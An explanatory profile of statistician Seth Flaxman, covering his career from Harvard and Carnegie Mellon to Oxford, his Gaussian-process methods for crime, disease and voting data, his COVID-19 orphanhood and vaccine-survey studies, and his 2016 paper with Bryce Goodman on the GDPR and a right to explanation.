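# Seth Flaxman: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to Oxford

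## Education, posts and range of work

Seth Flaxman is an associate professor in the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science and a tutorial fellow of Jesus College. He develops statistical methods for data recorded by place and time, such as crimes or cases of a disease, and applies them to public health and social policy. Three pieces of work stand out: his methods based on Gaussian processes, a flexible family of statistical models; a 2016 paper with Bryce Goodman on European data protection law and automated decisions; and a 2020 model of how much lockdowns and similar measures slowed COVID-19 in Europe.

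Seth Flaxman is a statistician who has worked in departments of statistics, then mathematics, and now computer science, but his subject has hardly changed. In his profile on the Oxford department's site, *Seth Flaxman*, he describes it as spatiotemporal statistics and Bayesian machine learning for public policy and social science. He is easy to confuse with Abraham Flaxman, a global health researcher who also took a PhD at Carnegie Mellon, and with another Seth Flaxman, who co-founded the American voting organisation Democracy Works.

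### Posts since 2004

Flaxman studied mathematics and computer science at Harvard College from 2004 to 2008, then went to Switzerland. He was at the Media and Design Laboratory of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne from 2008 to 2010 and in the Mortality and Burden of Disease Unit of the World Health Organization in Geneva from 2010 to 2011. According to the Oxford Sparks profile *Seth Flaxman*, the questions he helped with in those years included how many people in the world are blind and how many have hearing loss.

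Flaxman then did his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh (2011-2015), followed by a postdoc in Oxford's Department of Statistics (2015-2017). Some of his work from that period lies well outside public policy. With Jakob Runge and others, he published a method for finding which variables in a large set of time series drive which others, and tested it on the climate system and the human heart. In 2017 he moved to Imperial College London as a lecturer in the Department of Mathematics, a post that the University of Oxford describes as joint with Imperial's Data Science Institute. Imperial made him a senior lecturer in 2019.

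He returned to Oxford between November 2020 and October 2021. Samsung (2020) still gave his affiliation as Imperial in a notice of 4 November 2020, and the photograph on his profile page at Jesus College, Oxford (*Dr Seth Flaxman*) dates from October 2021. In July 2026 the computer science department still listed him as an associate professor and tutorial fellow. At Jesus College he teaches computer science to undergraduates and machine learning to postgraduates.

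### The joint PhD

Carnegie Mellon's doctorate in machine learning and public policy was a joint programme of the Machine Learning Department, which is part of the School of Computer Science, and Heinz College, the university's school of information systems and public policy. Daniel Neill set it up and directed it. In his curriculum vitae, *Daniel B. Neill*, he calls it the first of its kind and says its students were meant both to develop new machine learning tools and to apply them to real policy problems.

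Neill ran a doctoral research seminar on machine learning and policy every spring from 2009 to 2016, based on current articles and the participants' own projects. He also taught a series of courses on a different subject each year: learning from crowds in 2012, very large datasets in 2013, and detecting events and patterns in 2014.

Flaxman finished his PhD in August 2015 with a thesis entitled *Machine Learning in Space and Time*, according to *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* (2026). Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Seth R. Flaxman* lists Alexander Smola and Neill as his advisers, and Neill describes himself as Flaxman's primary research adviser. Flaxman's later papers draw on both advisers' fields. Neill had written his thesis on detecting clusters in space and time, with disease outbreaks as a main application. Smola was a leading figure in kernel methods, the branch of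 machine learning that compares data points through a measure of similarity.

### Bayesian inference in two towns

Nearly all of this work uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities (the prior) and updates it with data to get a new distribution (the posterior).

Suppose a disease affects about 1% of people across a region, and a statistician wants the rate in two of its towns. The small town has 6 cases among 200 residents, and the large one has 600 among 20,000. Both rates are 3%, but the small town's is less reliable because three or four chance cases could account for its excess.

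Let the prior for each town carry as much weight as 200 imaginary residents with 2 cases among them, which is the regional 1%. (In technical terms this is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 198.) The update is then plain addition:

- Small town: (2 + 6) cases among (200 + 200) residents, or 2.0%.
- Large town: (2 + 600) cases among (200 + 20,000) residents, or 2.98%.

The prior pulls the small town's estimate halfway to the regional figure and barely moves the large town's. The posterior also shows how uncertain each estimate is, through a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the unknown rate with 95% probability, given the model and the data. The interval is about 0.9% to 3.6% for the small town and about 2.75% to 3.2% for the large one.

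The example took the regional 1% as known. In practice the statistician usually has to estimate it from the towns' data, along with how much the towns differ. A hierarchical model with partial pooling does this. It estimates a separate rate for each town but also uses data from the other towns, relying on them most where a town has little data of its own. Complete pooling would give all the towns one shared rate and hide any real differences between them. With no pooling, the small town's estimate would stay at 3%. Flaxman's COVID-19 model treats European countries in much the same way as the towns here. Partial pooling helps only to the extent that the groups resemble one another, and it would give a worse estimate for a small town with an unusual water supply.

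### Online news and filter bubbles

A "filter bubble" is the supposed result of search engines and social networks showing people only what they already agree with. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016), Flaxman (first author), Sharad Goel and Justin Rao looked for filter bubbles in the web-browsing histories of 50,000 people in the United States who regularly read news online. The data recorded what people opened and how they got there, whereas earlier studies based on questionnaires relied on people's memory.

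The study linked articles reached through social networks or search engines to a greater average ideological distance between individual readers, as the filter bubble theory predicts. It also linked them to more exposure to the side of politics that the reader liked less, which the theory does not predict.

Two readers' news diets can move further apart even as each reader sees more of the other side, as an invented example shows. News outlets are scored from 0 (left) to 1 (right). One reader visits only a centre-left site at 0.45 and another only a centre-right site at 0.55, both by typing in the address. They are 0.10 apart, and neither sees the other side. Both then start following links from friends instead. The first reads three articles at 0.30 and one at 0.60, and the second reads three at 0.70 and one at 0.40. Their averages are now 0.375 and 0.625, a gap of 0.25, but a quarter of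 what each reads comes from the other side.

The third finding probably matters most for the public argument. The great majority of online news reading came from people going directly to the home pages of their favourite outlets, mostly mainstream ones, so search and social media could influence only a limited part of the total. Because the study is observational, it can't show what the same people would have read without social networks, and reading habits may have changed in the more than ten years since.

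### Large surveys and the big data paradox

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), checked three surveys against the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between January and May 2021. Like the case of the two towns, the study concerns how far to trust an estimate, but here the larger sample was the worse one. Flaxman is listed last of the six authors on the Machine Learning & Global Health Network's publication list, a position that usually goes to a senior author in this field.

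| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a week | close to the official count |

The explanation rests on an identity that Xiao-Li Meng, one of the co-authors, had published in 2018. For a simple average,

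error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, and σ is the spread of the quantity in the population. ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and what the survey asks about, in this case being vaccinated. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and it shrinks as the population grows. If vaccinated people are slightly more likely to respond, ρ does not shrink as the population grows, and the formula multiplies it by the square root of N/n.

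A small bias in who responds is enough to cause a large error. For example, with about 255 million adults, 250,000 responses and a true uptake of 60%, σ is about 0.49 and the square root is about 32. An error of 0.17 then needs a ρ of only 0.011, a correlation that nobody would notice in the responses themselves. A random sample of about eight people would have a typical error of that size, which fits the paper's statement that 250,000 responses can be no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

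The "paradox" is that more responses narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate any closer to the truth, so a wrong answer looks more certain. The usual formula for the margin assumes a random sample, and for 250,000 responses it gives about 0.2 percentage points either way. Both large surveys weighted their responses to match the population on some characteristics, but the error remained. Delphi-Facebook could still be informative about changes over time or differences between places if its bias stayed roughly constant, an assumption that would need checking.

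### Children who lost parents to COVID-19

In *Global minimum estimates of children affected by COVID-19-associated orphanhood and deaths of caregivers* (2021), Susan Hillis, Juliette Unwin and colleagues estimated how many children had lost a parent to COVID-19, because no country kept a running count. Flaxman was again the last author.

The team multiplied the number of deaths at each age, for men and women separately, by the average number of children under 18 that a person of that age and sex has, which they took from earlier fertility records. They added up the results and corrected for children who lost both parents to get the expected number of bereaved children. They did this for 21 countries, which accounted for about three quarters of the world's recorded COVID-19 deaths, and extended the result to the rest of the world using the relation between a country's fertility rate and its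 number of orphans per death. They also included the loss of grandparents who lived with the children and looked after them.

By this estimate, 1.13 million children lost a parent or custodial grandparent from March 2020 to the end of April 2021 (95% credible interval 884,000 to 1.19 million). Including other grandparents who lived in the household raised the figure to 1.56 million. Two to five times as many children lost fathers as lost mothers, depending on the country.

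Two later papers, both co-authored by Flaxman, raised the total considerably. Unwin, Hillis and colleagues (2022) estimated that about 5.2 million children had lost a parent or caregiver by the end of October 2021. Hillis and colleagues (2022) then updated the estimate to 10.5 million by May 2022, using the World Health Organization's new estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without a pandemic). Of these children, 7.5 million had lost one or both parents.

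The rise from 1.56 million to 10.5 million reflects both new bereavement as the pandemic continued and higher estimates of how many adults had died, especially in countries that register few deaths. The method also assumes that adults who died of COVID-19 had as many children as others of their age and sex, which is a weakness because the disease did not affect people at random. The order of magnitude is more reliable than any of the individual totals.

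Flaxman has continued this line of work. He oversees statistics for the Global Reference Group for Children Affected by Crisis, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Seth Flaxman*.

### The research network and two awards

Many of the co-authors on the pandemic papers also belong to the Machine Learning & Global Health Network, which Flaxman co-founded in 2022. The network held its opening workshop in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. In early 2025 it had 9 principal investigators, 6 postdocs and more than 20 students in London, Oxford, Bristol, Copenhagen, Kaiserslautern and Singapore. It advertised a week-long course in Cape Town that March on statistics and machine learning for population health in Africa.

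Samsung named Flaxman one of its five AI Researchers of the Year in 2020, the first year of the award. The other four worked at American universities. The prize was for researchers under 35 and came with $30,000 (Dunning, 2020, *Imperial academic scoops a Samsung AI Researcher of the Year Award*). Samsung singled out his work on COVID-19 in its citation.

The other award that Oxford Martin School lists among Flaxman's honours is the SPI-M-O Award for Modelling and Data Support (2022). SPI-M-O was the group of modellers that advised the British government during the pandemic. Vallance and Whitty (2022), the government's chief scientific adviser and England's chief medical officer, explain in *SPI-M-O Award for Modelling and Data Support*, a letter to another recipient, that the award carries no money and is given to thank people for exceptional contributions outside their usual work. According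 to van Elsland, in *Imperial Real-time Modelling Team receives Award for Modelling and Data Support*, it went to all twenty-four members of Imperial's COVID-19 response team who had contributed to SPI-M-O's work.

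## Gaussian processes for crime, disease and voting data

In the example of the two towns, the prior pulled both towards the same regional rate, wherever they were in the region. With real data we can usually do better, because neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other, and so do consecutive weeks. A Gaussian process builds that expectation into the prior. Much of Flaxman's work on methods has focused on making Gaussian processes fast enough for large datasets and fitting them to counts of events such as crimes.

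### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The function might give the level of air pollution at every point on a map. A mean function and a kernel define the process. Analysts often subtract the average from the data and set the mean function to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two points, which measures how strongly they vary together. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the points and ℓ is a length-scale. This kernel is 0.61 for points one length-scale apart and 0.01 for points three length-scales apart, so the values at distant points are almost unrelated.

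Given n noisy measurements, the posterior mean at a set of new points is

K*(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

- y is the list of n measurements, with the mean already subtracted.
- K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between every pair of measured points.
- σ²I adds the noise variance σ² to the diagonal of K. The noisier the measurements, the less each one counts.
- K* holds the kernel values between the new points and the measured ones, so nearby measurements get more weight.

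The inverse in the middle keeps the model from counting the same information twice. Suppose a pollution sensor reads 1 unit above average, the noise variance is 0.25, and the kernel value is 1 at zero distance and 0.8 between the sensor and a nearby school. The estimate for the school is 0.8 × 1/1.25 = 0.64, and the variance there falls from 1 to 0.49. A second sensor on the same lamp post, also reading 1, raises the estimate only to 0.71, because it mostly repeats the first. Every prediction combines all the measurements in this way, so with a large dataset it is hard to explain a prediction to a person it affects.

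Computing the inverse also takes the most computation. To solve n equations in n unknowns, a computer eliminates the unknowns one by one, and each elimination changes up to n² entries of the matrix. The work grows with n³, so ten times as many points take a thousand times as long. The computer must also store the n² entries of the matrix. To estimate the length-scale from the data, it must repeat the calculation for each value it tries.

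### Counts on a grid

*Fast Kronecker Inference in Gaussian Processes with non-Gaussian Likelihoods* (Flaxman, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to avoid this computational burden for counts of events. The paper appeared the year Flaxman finished his thesis, and both his advisers were co-authors.

Their main example is the log-Gaussian Cox process, a standard model for events scattered over space and time. The analyst divides the study area and period into cells and counts the events in each. The count in cell i follows a Poisson distribution with mean exp(f(sᵢ)), where sᵢ is the cell's position and f is a Gaussian process. The exponential keeps the expected count positive.

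The shortcut works when the data form a full grid, covering every combination of place and week, and the kernel is a kernel for place multiplied by a kernel for time. The large matrix K is then the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for place and one for time. It consists of copies of the time matrix, each multiplied by one entry of the place matrix. The computer can work with the two small matrices without building K.

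With 100 places and 100 weeks there are 10,000 points, and a direct solution takes about 10,000³ = 10¹² operations. When K is in Kronecker form, the computer can multiply it by a vector by arranging the vector's 10,000 entries in a 100 × 100 table, then multiplying the table by the place matrix on one side and the time matrix on the other. Each of these multiplications takes 100³ operations, so the whole product takes about 2 million operations. The computer also stores only the two small matrices, which have 20,000 entries in total, instead of the 100 million entries of K.

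For measurements with normal noise, this is nearly all the method needs. Adding the same σ² to every diagonal entry of K leaves its eigenvectors unchanged, so the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the small matrices give the exact inverse of K + σ²I. This shortcut fails for counts, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the noise differs between busy and quiet cells. A diagonal matrix W⁻¹ with a different entry for each cell replaces σ²I, and K + W⁻¹ no longer splits into small matrices. The posterior also has no exact formula.

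Flaxman and colleagues handled the missing formula with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Newton's method finds the peak in a few steps, each of which requires solving a linear system with the matrix B = I + W^½KW^½. They solved these systems by conjugate gradients, a method that repeatedly improves a guess and needs only products of B with a vector. These products are quick to compute because multiplying by W^½ rescales each entry and multiplying by K uses the Kronecker form.

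Iterative methods need many such products. In the example above, ten Newton steps with 50 iterations each would take 500 products, or about 10⁹ operations, still a thousandth of the number needed for one direct solution. In practice the number of iterations did not depend on the number of points. Because the iterations continue to machine precision, this part of the method gives the same answer as a direct solution of the Laplace approximation.

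Choosing the kernel's settings needs a second approximation, because the quantity to maximise contains the log-determinant log|I + KW|, which has no Kronecker form. The paper replaces it with an upper bound that Miroslav Fiedler published in 1971, Σ log(1 + eᵢwᵢ), where eᵢ and wᵢ are the eigenvalues of K and W in order of size. In tests, the bound was between one and two times the true value. With a million observations, it took 0.24 seconds to compute, compared with 600 seconds for the more accurate of two low-rank approximations.

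The method requires a grid and a kernel that factorises. The grid can have gaps. About 56% of one rectangular grid, for example, lay outside Chicago's boundaries. The method fills these cells with imaginary observations and then ignores their effect. *Change Surfaces for Expressive Multidimensional Changepoints and Counterfactual Prediction* (2018) used the same conjugate gradient step for sums of Kronecker products, where the basic shortcut also fails.

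### Assaults in Chicago

The 2015 paper tested the method on 233,088 assaults that Chicago recorded from 2004 to 2013. The model used weekly counts for each square-mile cell from the first eight years to forecast each week of the last two. Its time kernel was a mixture of 20 components that could pick up cycles of any length. The model found a long-term decline, a yearly cycle and a 97-week cycle that the team could not explain.

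In the table, a log-likelihood closer to zero means that the model gave the actual counts a higher probability.

| Method | Forecast error (RMSE) | Forecast log-likelihood | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, count data | 1.26 | −33,916 | 2.8 hours |
| Kronecker with low-rank approximation | 1.24 | −172,879 | 9 hours |
| Kronecker with normal noise | 1.28 | −352,320 | 22 minutes |
| Inducing points (FITC) | 1.77 | −42,897 | 4.5 hours |
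| Sparse spectrum | 1.26 | −82,781 | 2.8 hours |
| Past average carried forward | 1.84 | −306,430 | not given |

The new method's central forecasts were no more accurate than those of three of its rivals, but it was better at estimating uncertainty. The version with normal noise ran in 22 minutes and had almost the same forecast error, but its intervals were far too narrow. A police department or health service that has to plan for bad weeks may benefit more from accurate intervals than from a slightly lower average error.

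### Is gun violence contagious?

Shootings cluster in certain streets and at certain hours. This might be because each shooting provokes others, or because some places are always dangerous on a Saturday night. Standard tests for clustering cannot separate these explanations. Loeffler and Flaxman tried to separate them in *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016), using data from acoustic sensors in Washington, D.C. The *Journal of Quantitative Criminology* published the study in 2018.

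The sensors recorded 6,668 gunfire events in 2011, while police recorded 577 firearm assaults. Loeffler and Flaxman used data from 2010 to 2012. They removed the days around New Year and the Fourth of July, which accounted for 36% of all events, and merged events within a minute and 100 metres of each other. This left 9,410 shootings.

Their model is a Hawkes process, a type of model also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks, rather than a Gaussian process. The rate of shootings at place s and time t is

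λ(s, t) = m₀μ(s, t) + θ Σ g(s − sᵢ, t − tᵢ)

The first term is a background rate that varies smoothly across the city and over time. The second adds a rise in risk after each earlier shooting i that fades with distance and time. θ is the average number of further shootings that one shooting triggers.

The estimate of θ was 0.13, with a 95% credible interval of 0.12 to 0.13, so a hundred shootings would lead to about 13 more, those 13 to one or two more, and the chain would die out. The typical range was 126 metres and 10 minutes, which fits a single gunfight better than a series of revenge shootings. Loeffler and Flaxman concluded that gun violence spreads, but only slightly, and that any response slower than a few minutes would come too late to stop the spread.

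The estimate depends on which events count as separate shootings. With the holidays included, θ, the share of shootings triggered by earlier ones, rose to 0.43. Holbrook, Loeffler and colleagues, including Flaxman, repeated the analysis in *Scalable Bayesian inference for self-excitatory stochastic processes* (2020), using more than 55,000 events from 2006 to 2019, again without the holidays. They estimated θ at 0.15, close to the first result, but the range shrank to 69.5 metres and one minute. When they removed the 8% of events that closely followed another nearby, the range grew to 262 metres and 46 minutes. The low share of triggered shootings therefore looks fairly reliable, but the exact range does not. They also noted that some "triggered" events may be several shots by one person, and that retaliation can come weeks later, which a model with a single time scale would miss.

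Contagion may also spread between people who know each other rather than between neighbouring streets. A National Academies presentation lists the Washington figure of 0.13 beside 0.63 from a Chicago study by Green, Horel and Papachristos, which followed networks of people who had offended together. The two figures measure different things, so a low figure for streets does not rule out a high one for social networks.

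### Forecasting crime in Portland

In 2016 the US National Institute of Justice announced a contest to forecast where people in Portland, Oregon, would call the police. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues describe their entry in *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* (2018). It won 9 of the 40 prizes in the category for large businesses, tying for first place.

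Contestants received 958,499 records of 911 calls from March 2012 to February 2017. They had to mark the cells where they expected the most calls over periods of one week to three months, starting on 1 March 2017. The marked cells could cover at most 0.75 square miles of the city's 148. The four categories were burglary, street crime, car theft and all calls. One of the two scores, the prediction efficiency index, divides the number of crimes in the marked cells by the highest number possible for any set of cells with the same total area.

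The team again started from a log-Gaussian Cox process, but this time used random Fourier features, which approximate the Gaussian process by a weighted sum of sine and cosine waves of random frequencies. Fitting the weights is then a form of ordinary regression, which takes time proportional to the number of cells. The team also added smoothed maps of past crime from several earlier periods to the model. They chose the cell size, the amount of smoothing and the other settings by testing very many combinations on earlier years.

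After the contest, Flaxman and colleagues compared their model with a standard smoothed map of recent crime. Their model did better in 18 of 20 forecasts, with an average gain of 0.16 in the efficiency index. The Gaussian process contributed little. Leaving it out lowered the index by 0.05 on average, and in 5 of the 20 forecasts the full model did no better than the simpler one. They acknowledge that most of the gain came from carefully tuning a simple method. Tuning mattered most for rare crimes. For car theft over one week, 41% of the combinations they tried scored zero.

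In the paper, the team acknowledges the debate about fairness in policing and says it concentrated on accuracy because accuracy is "a necessary precondition to considerations of fairness". The team does not analyse whether the police records were biased or what would happen if police acted on the forecasts.

Ensign, Friedler and Neville had already objected on the second point in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). If a forecast sends officers to a neighbourhood, they record crimes there that they would have missed if sent elsewhere. Those records raise the next forecast, and officers return to the same neighbourhood whatever its true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues proved that this happens in a mathematical model of predictive policing. Earlier, Kristian Lum and William Isaac had run the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, on drug crime records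 from Oakland, California. They found that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods (The Markup, 2021).

Portland's data came from calls by the public. In the model of Ensign and colleagues, such reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it unless someone also corrects the inputs. The argument for putting accuracy first also has a gap, because the contest scored forecasts against later calls. A forecast could therefore score well while reproducing any bias in who calls the police and about whom.

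### How groups voted

Ballots are secret, but official results give totals for each area, and the census describes who lives there. Ecological inference uses these data to estimate how different groups voted. It is notoriously risky because different voting patterns can produce the same totals. Suppose 20% of voters in area A belong to a certain group and a candidate gets 40% of the vote there, while in area B 60% belong to the group and the candidate gets 60%. These totals fit exactly if 80% of the group and 30% of everyone else support the candidate in both areas. They fit equally well if group membership makes no difference and the candidate is just more popular in area B.

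Flaxman, Yu-Xiang Wang and Smola introduced their approach in 2015 with the 2012 presidential election. They used samples of anonymous individual census records, which show combinations of characteristics such as age, sex, race and income. The method, distribution regression, has three steps:

1. Convert each person's record into a list of numerical features with a kernel method, and average the features over the people in each area.
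2. Fit a regression that predicts each area's vote from its average.
3. Average the features again over one group only, such as women under 30, and apply the fitted regression to estimate that group's vote.

The estimates of support for Barack Obama matched exit polls in the few states that had them, and the method also gave estimates for the other states.

In *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Election using ecological inference and distribution regression*, Flaxman, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) applied the method to the next election within a week of the vote. They modelled three outcomes: voting for Donald Trump, voting for Hillary Clinton, and either voting for someone else or not voting. They produced estimates like those of an exit poll, including for groups that exit polls do not report. They also looked for the census variables that best predicted each outcome.

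More detailed census data rule out some explanations but can't resolve cases like areas A and B. Another approach is to ask people directly. *Voting patterns in 2016* (2018) fitted a model to pre-election polls and used census counts to weight each demographic group. Unlike area totals, polls link each person's characteristics to their own answer, but some people may be more likely to respond than others, as in the vaccine surveys. Agreement between the two approaches is better evidence than either alone.

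### Neural networks in place of spatial priors

The Kronecker method needs a grid, but disease data often come by district. Bayesian software also tends to explore the posterior in thousands of random steps, and a Gaussian process requires a heavy matrix calculation at each one. In *PriorVAE* (2021), Elizaveta Semenova and colleagues moved most of that computation to a single training stage beforehand. Flaxman, the last author, helped conceive the method and supervised the work.

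Researchers first draw many random maps from the Gaussian process prior for a fixed set of places. A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, then learns to compress each map into a short list of numbers and rebuild the map from it. After training, only the second network, the decoder, is needed. It turns independent normal random numbers into maps that closely resemble draws from the prior. The decoder replaces the Gaussian process in the statistical model, so the software only has to explore the short list of numbers.

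The drawback is that the places are fixed in advance, as *Deep learning and MCMC with aggVAE for shifting administrative boundaries* (2023) notes in an application to malaria in Kenya. πVAE, a related method by some of the same researchers, can predict at new locations but is more complicated to train. Other researchers have taken up the idea in *Variational Autoencoded Multivariate Spatial Fay-Herriot Models* (2025), which uses a decoder in the same way in models that produce estimates for small areas.

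Flaxman's group has since turned to neural processes, which also skip exploring the posterior. A neural process trains on many example datasets, learning to predict hidden values in each from the visible ones. It can then make predictions for a new dataset in one pass, without refitting. *Scalable Spatiotemporal Inference with Biased Scan Attention Transformer Neural Processes* (Jenson, Navott and colleagues, 2025), with Flaxman as last author, presented one such model, BSA-TNP. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference, in 2026.

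BSA-TNP is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. To predict the value at a new point, it repeatedly takes weighted averages of information from the observed points. In a standard transformer the weights come from comparing the points' internal representations. BSA-TNP adds a term that depends on the distance d between two points,

b = Σ αₘ exp(−βₘd²)

where training sets αₘ and βₘ. Each part of the sum has the shape of the kernel at the start of this section, so the old assumption that near things are related returns inside the network. It costs only 384 extra parameters in the default version. Because the term uses distance and not position, a model trained in one region can work in another.

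The second innovation saves memory. With 100,000 observed points and a million new ones, there are 10¹¹ pairs, and storing a four-byte number for each would take 400 gigabytes. BSA-TNP processes the pairs in blocks and keeps only running totals. Jenson and colleagues ran a prediction of this size in under a minute on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

They tested accuracy on simulated Gaussian process data, using a score where lower is better. BSA-TNP scored −0.32, against −0.27 for an earlier transformer without the distance term. When they shifted all the locations by 10 units, BSA-TNP's score stayed at −0.32 and the earlier model's rose to 20.19. On simulated epidemics, both models scored 0.19 in the original area, but the earlier model's score rose to 3.00 after a shift.

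In a more practical test, the team forecast air temperatures in Europe six hours ahead. Here they also compared BSA-TNP with a sparse Gaussian process, an approximate version that they fitted afresh to each task. BSA-TNP had a smaller error (0.23 against 0.34). Its 95% intervals were still slightly too narrow, containing the true value 90% of the time, compared with 71% for the sparse Gaussian process. BSA-TNP also avoided about 55 seconds of fitting per task, though this doesn't count the time to train the network.

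The computation BSA-TNP needs still grows with the square of the number of observed points, which makes it slow for dense data such as video. It also predicts each new point separately, given the observations, which is enough to map local risks but not to estimate the uncertainty of a regional total, because that depends on whether errors in neighbouring places are correlated. *Mamba Flow Matching Neural Processes* (Santoni, Charles and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Imperial that includes Semenova but not Flaxman, addresses both limits with a model that predicts all the points jointly and needs computation proportional to their number. On American temperature data, the model ran 114 to 784 times as fast as the strongest earlier model that predicts jointly. One pass over a million points took less than a second, though the team checked the quality of its predictions only up to 5,580 points.

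## The 2016 paper on European data protection law and explanations of algorithms

In 2016 Flaxman was a postdoc in statistics at Oxford, and Bryce Goodman was at the Oxford Internet Institute, the university's department for social research on the internet. Goodman had written a master's thesis on algorithmic discrimination and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted that April and which has applied since May 2018. They wrote a short guide to the new law for machine learning researchers and presented it at an interpretability workshop at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. *AI Magazine* published a revised version, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, in October 2017.

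The paper cites Goodman's thesis for the differences between the GDPR and the law it replaced. It also attributes the statistical idea of uncertainty bias to Goodman rather than Flaxman, citing Goodman's separate 2016 work. Lawyers paid most attention to the "right to explanation" in the paper's title and argued about it for years.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is based on contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention,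 express their point of view and contest the decision.

A 1995 directive contained a similar rule, but each country had to write it into national law and set its own fines. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, and covers foreign companies that process EU residents' data. Goodman and Flaxman thought Article 22 could affect credit scoring, insurance, advertising, recommendation systems and social networks, and might require "a complete overhaul of standard and widely used algorithmic techniques".

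They read Article 22 as a prohibition, which was not obvious from its wording. Brkan points out in *Do Algorithms Rule the World?* that a "right not to be subject to" a decision could also be a right that people have to invoke. A company could then lawfully make automated decisions about everyone who did not object. Brkan also compares the article to a Swiss cheese because it has so many exceptions. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

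### The dilemma over sensitive data

The GDPR places extra limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. Goodman and Flaxman consider two ways to read these limits.

On the minimal reading, the rule covers only variables that record a sensitive characteristic directly. A lender could comply by deleting the column for ethnic origin. But if people of one ethnic group mostly live in certain postcodes, a model that uses postcodes can still treat them differently, so the rule would be ineffective.

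On the maximal reading, the limits also cover every variable correlated with a sensitive one. This would remove the postcode, which may also contain legitimate information about who repays loans. In a large dataset, almost everything correlates with something sensitive, often through combinations that nobody would think to check. The rule would then be infeasible, because finding all these variables may be impossible and deleting them could leave a useless model.

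A lender faces this dilemma if its only remedy is to delete variables. The dilemma is weaker if the lender measures how its model treats each group and corrects the results, and the paper cites several methods for doing this. The paper presents the dilemma as a reason to study how discrimination arises in practice, not to give up on the rule.

### Uncertainty bias

Deleting variables also doesn't address uncertainty bias, which can arise even when the data contain no prejudice. It occurs only when one group is underrepresented in the data, making predictions about it less certain, and the algorithm favors more certain predictions.

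Goodman and Flaxman simulated a lender with data on 500 people from two groups, white and non-white. Everyone had the same 95% chance of repaying. The lender used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and granted a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of repaying was above 90%. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than about 30% of the population.

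A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Logistic regression works with the log-odds of a probability p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are 2.94 for 95% and 2.20 for 90%, so the interval may extend at most 0.75 below the estimate. For a group of n people, it extends

1.96 / √(n × 0.95 × 0.05)

below the estimate. This falls to 0.75 when n is about 145, or 29% of 500. The table assumes that each group in the sample repays at exactly 95%.

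| Group's size in a sample of 500 | Lower end of the interval | Loan? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (10%) | 84% | No |
| 100 (20%) | 89% | No |
| 145 (29%) | 90% | Borderline |
| 250 (50%) | 91% | Yes |
| 400 (80%) | 92% | Yes |

Whether a group reaches the threshold depends on the number of people in it, not its share of the population. In a dataset of 5,000 people, a group of 145 would reach the threshold with only 3% of the total. The 30% figure therefore applies to this sample size and this rule, and a large bank would rarely have trouble with a group defined by one characteristic.

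The example is also a little too simple for the point it illustrates. If the lender deleted the race variable, the model would treat all 500 people as one group and everyone would get a loan. The bias is harder to remove when a model combines occupation, location and spending habits, because some combinations are rare even in very large datasets. Partial pooling would help here, as it did for the small town in the earlier example.

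The bias can also grow over time. A lender has to lend to people to learn whether they repay, so a group that gets no loans adds no new data, while the lender becomes more certain about everyone else.

### What counts as an explanation

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR give people the right to know what data an organisation holds about them and how it uses that data. An organisation that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman combined this phrase with the safeguards in Article 22 to argue for a right to explanation, and asked what an explanation would have to contain.

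In their view, an explanation must at least show how the model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone can answer questions such as whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority, and which inputs matter most. A linear model meets this standard easily because each input has one weight. The paper lists Gaussian processes, Flaxman's speciality, among the models that are hard to interpret, and suggests that neural networks may be the hardest. It also describes a promising approach that doesn't require understanding a model's inner workings, which is to change the inputs to the finished model and measure how much the output changes.

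Goodman and Flaxman welcomed the pressure that the law would put on their field. They called the difficulties "good problems to have" because these would push researchers towards algorithms that are transparent and fair as well as efficient. They also believed that algorithms, "properly applied", could be more accurate, transparent and fair than human decision-makers, whose biases are well documented. They wrote that few, if any, decisions about using algorithms in society are "purely 'technical'".

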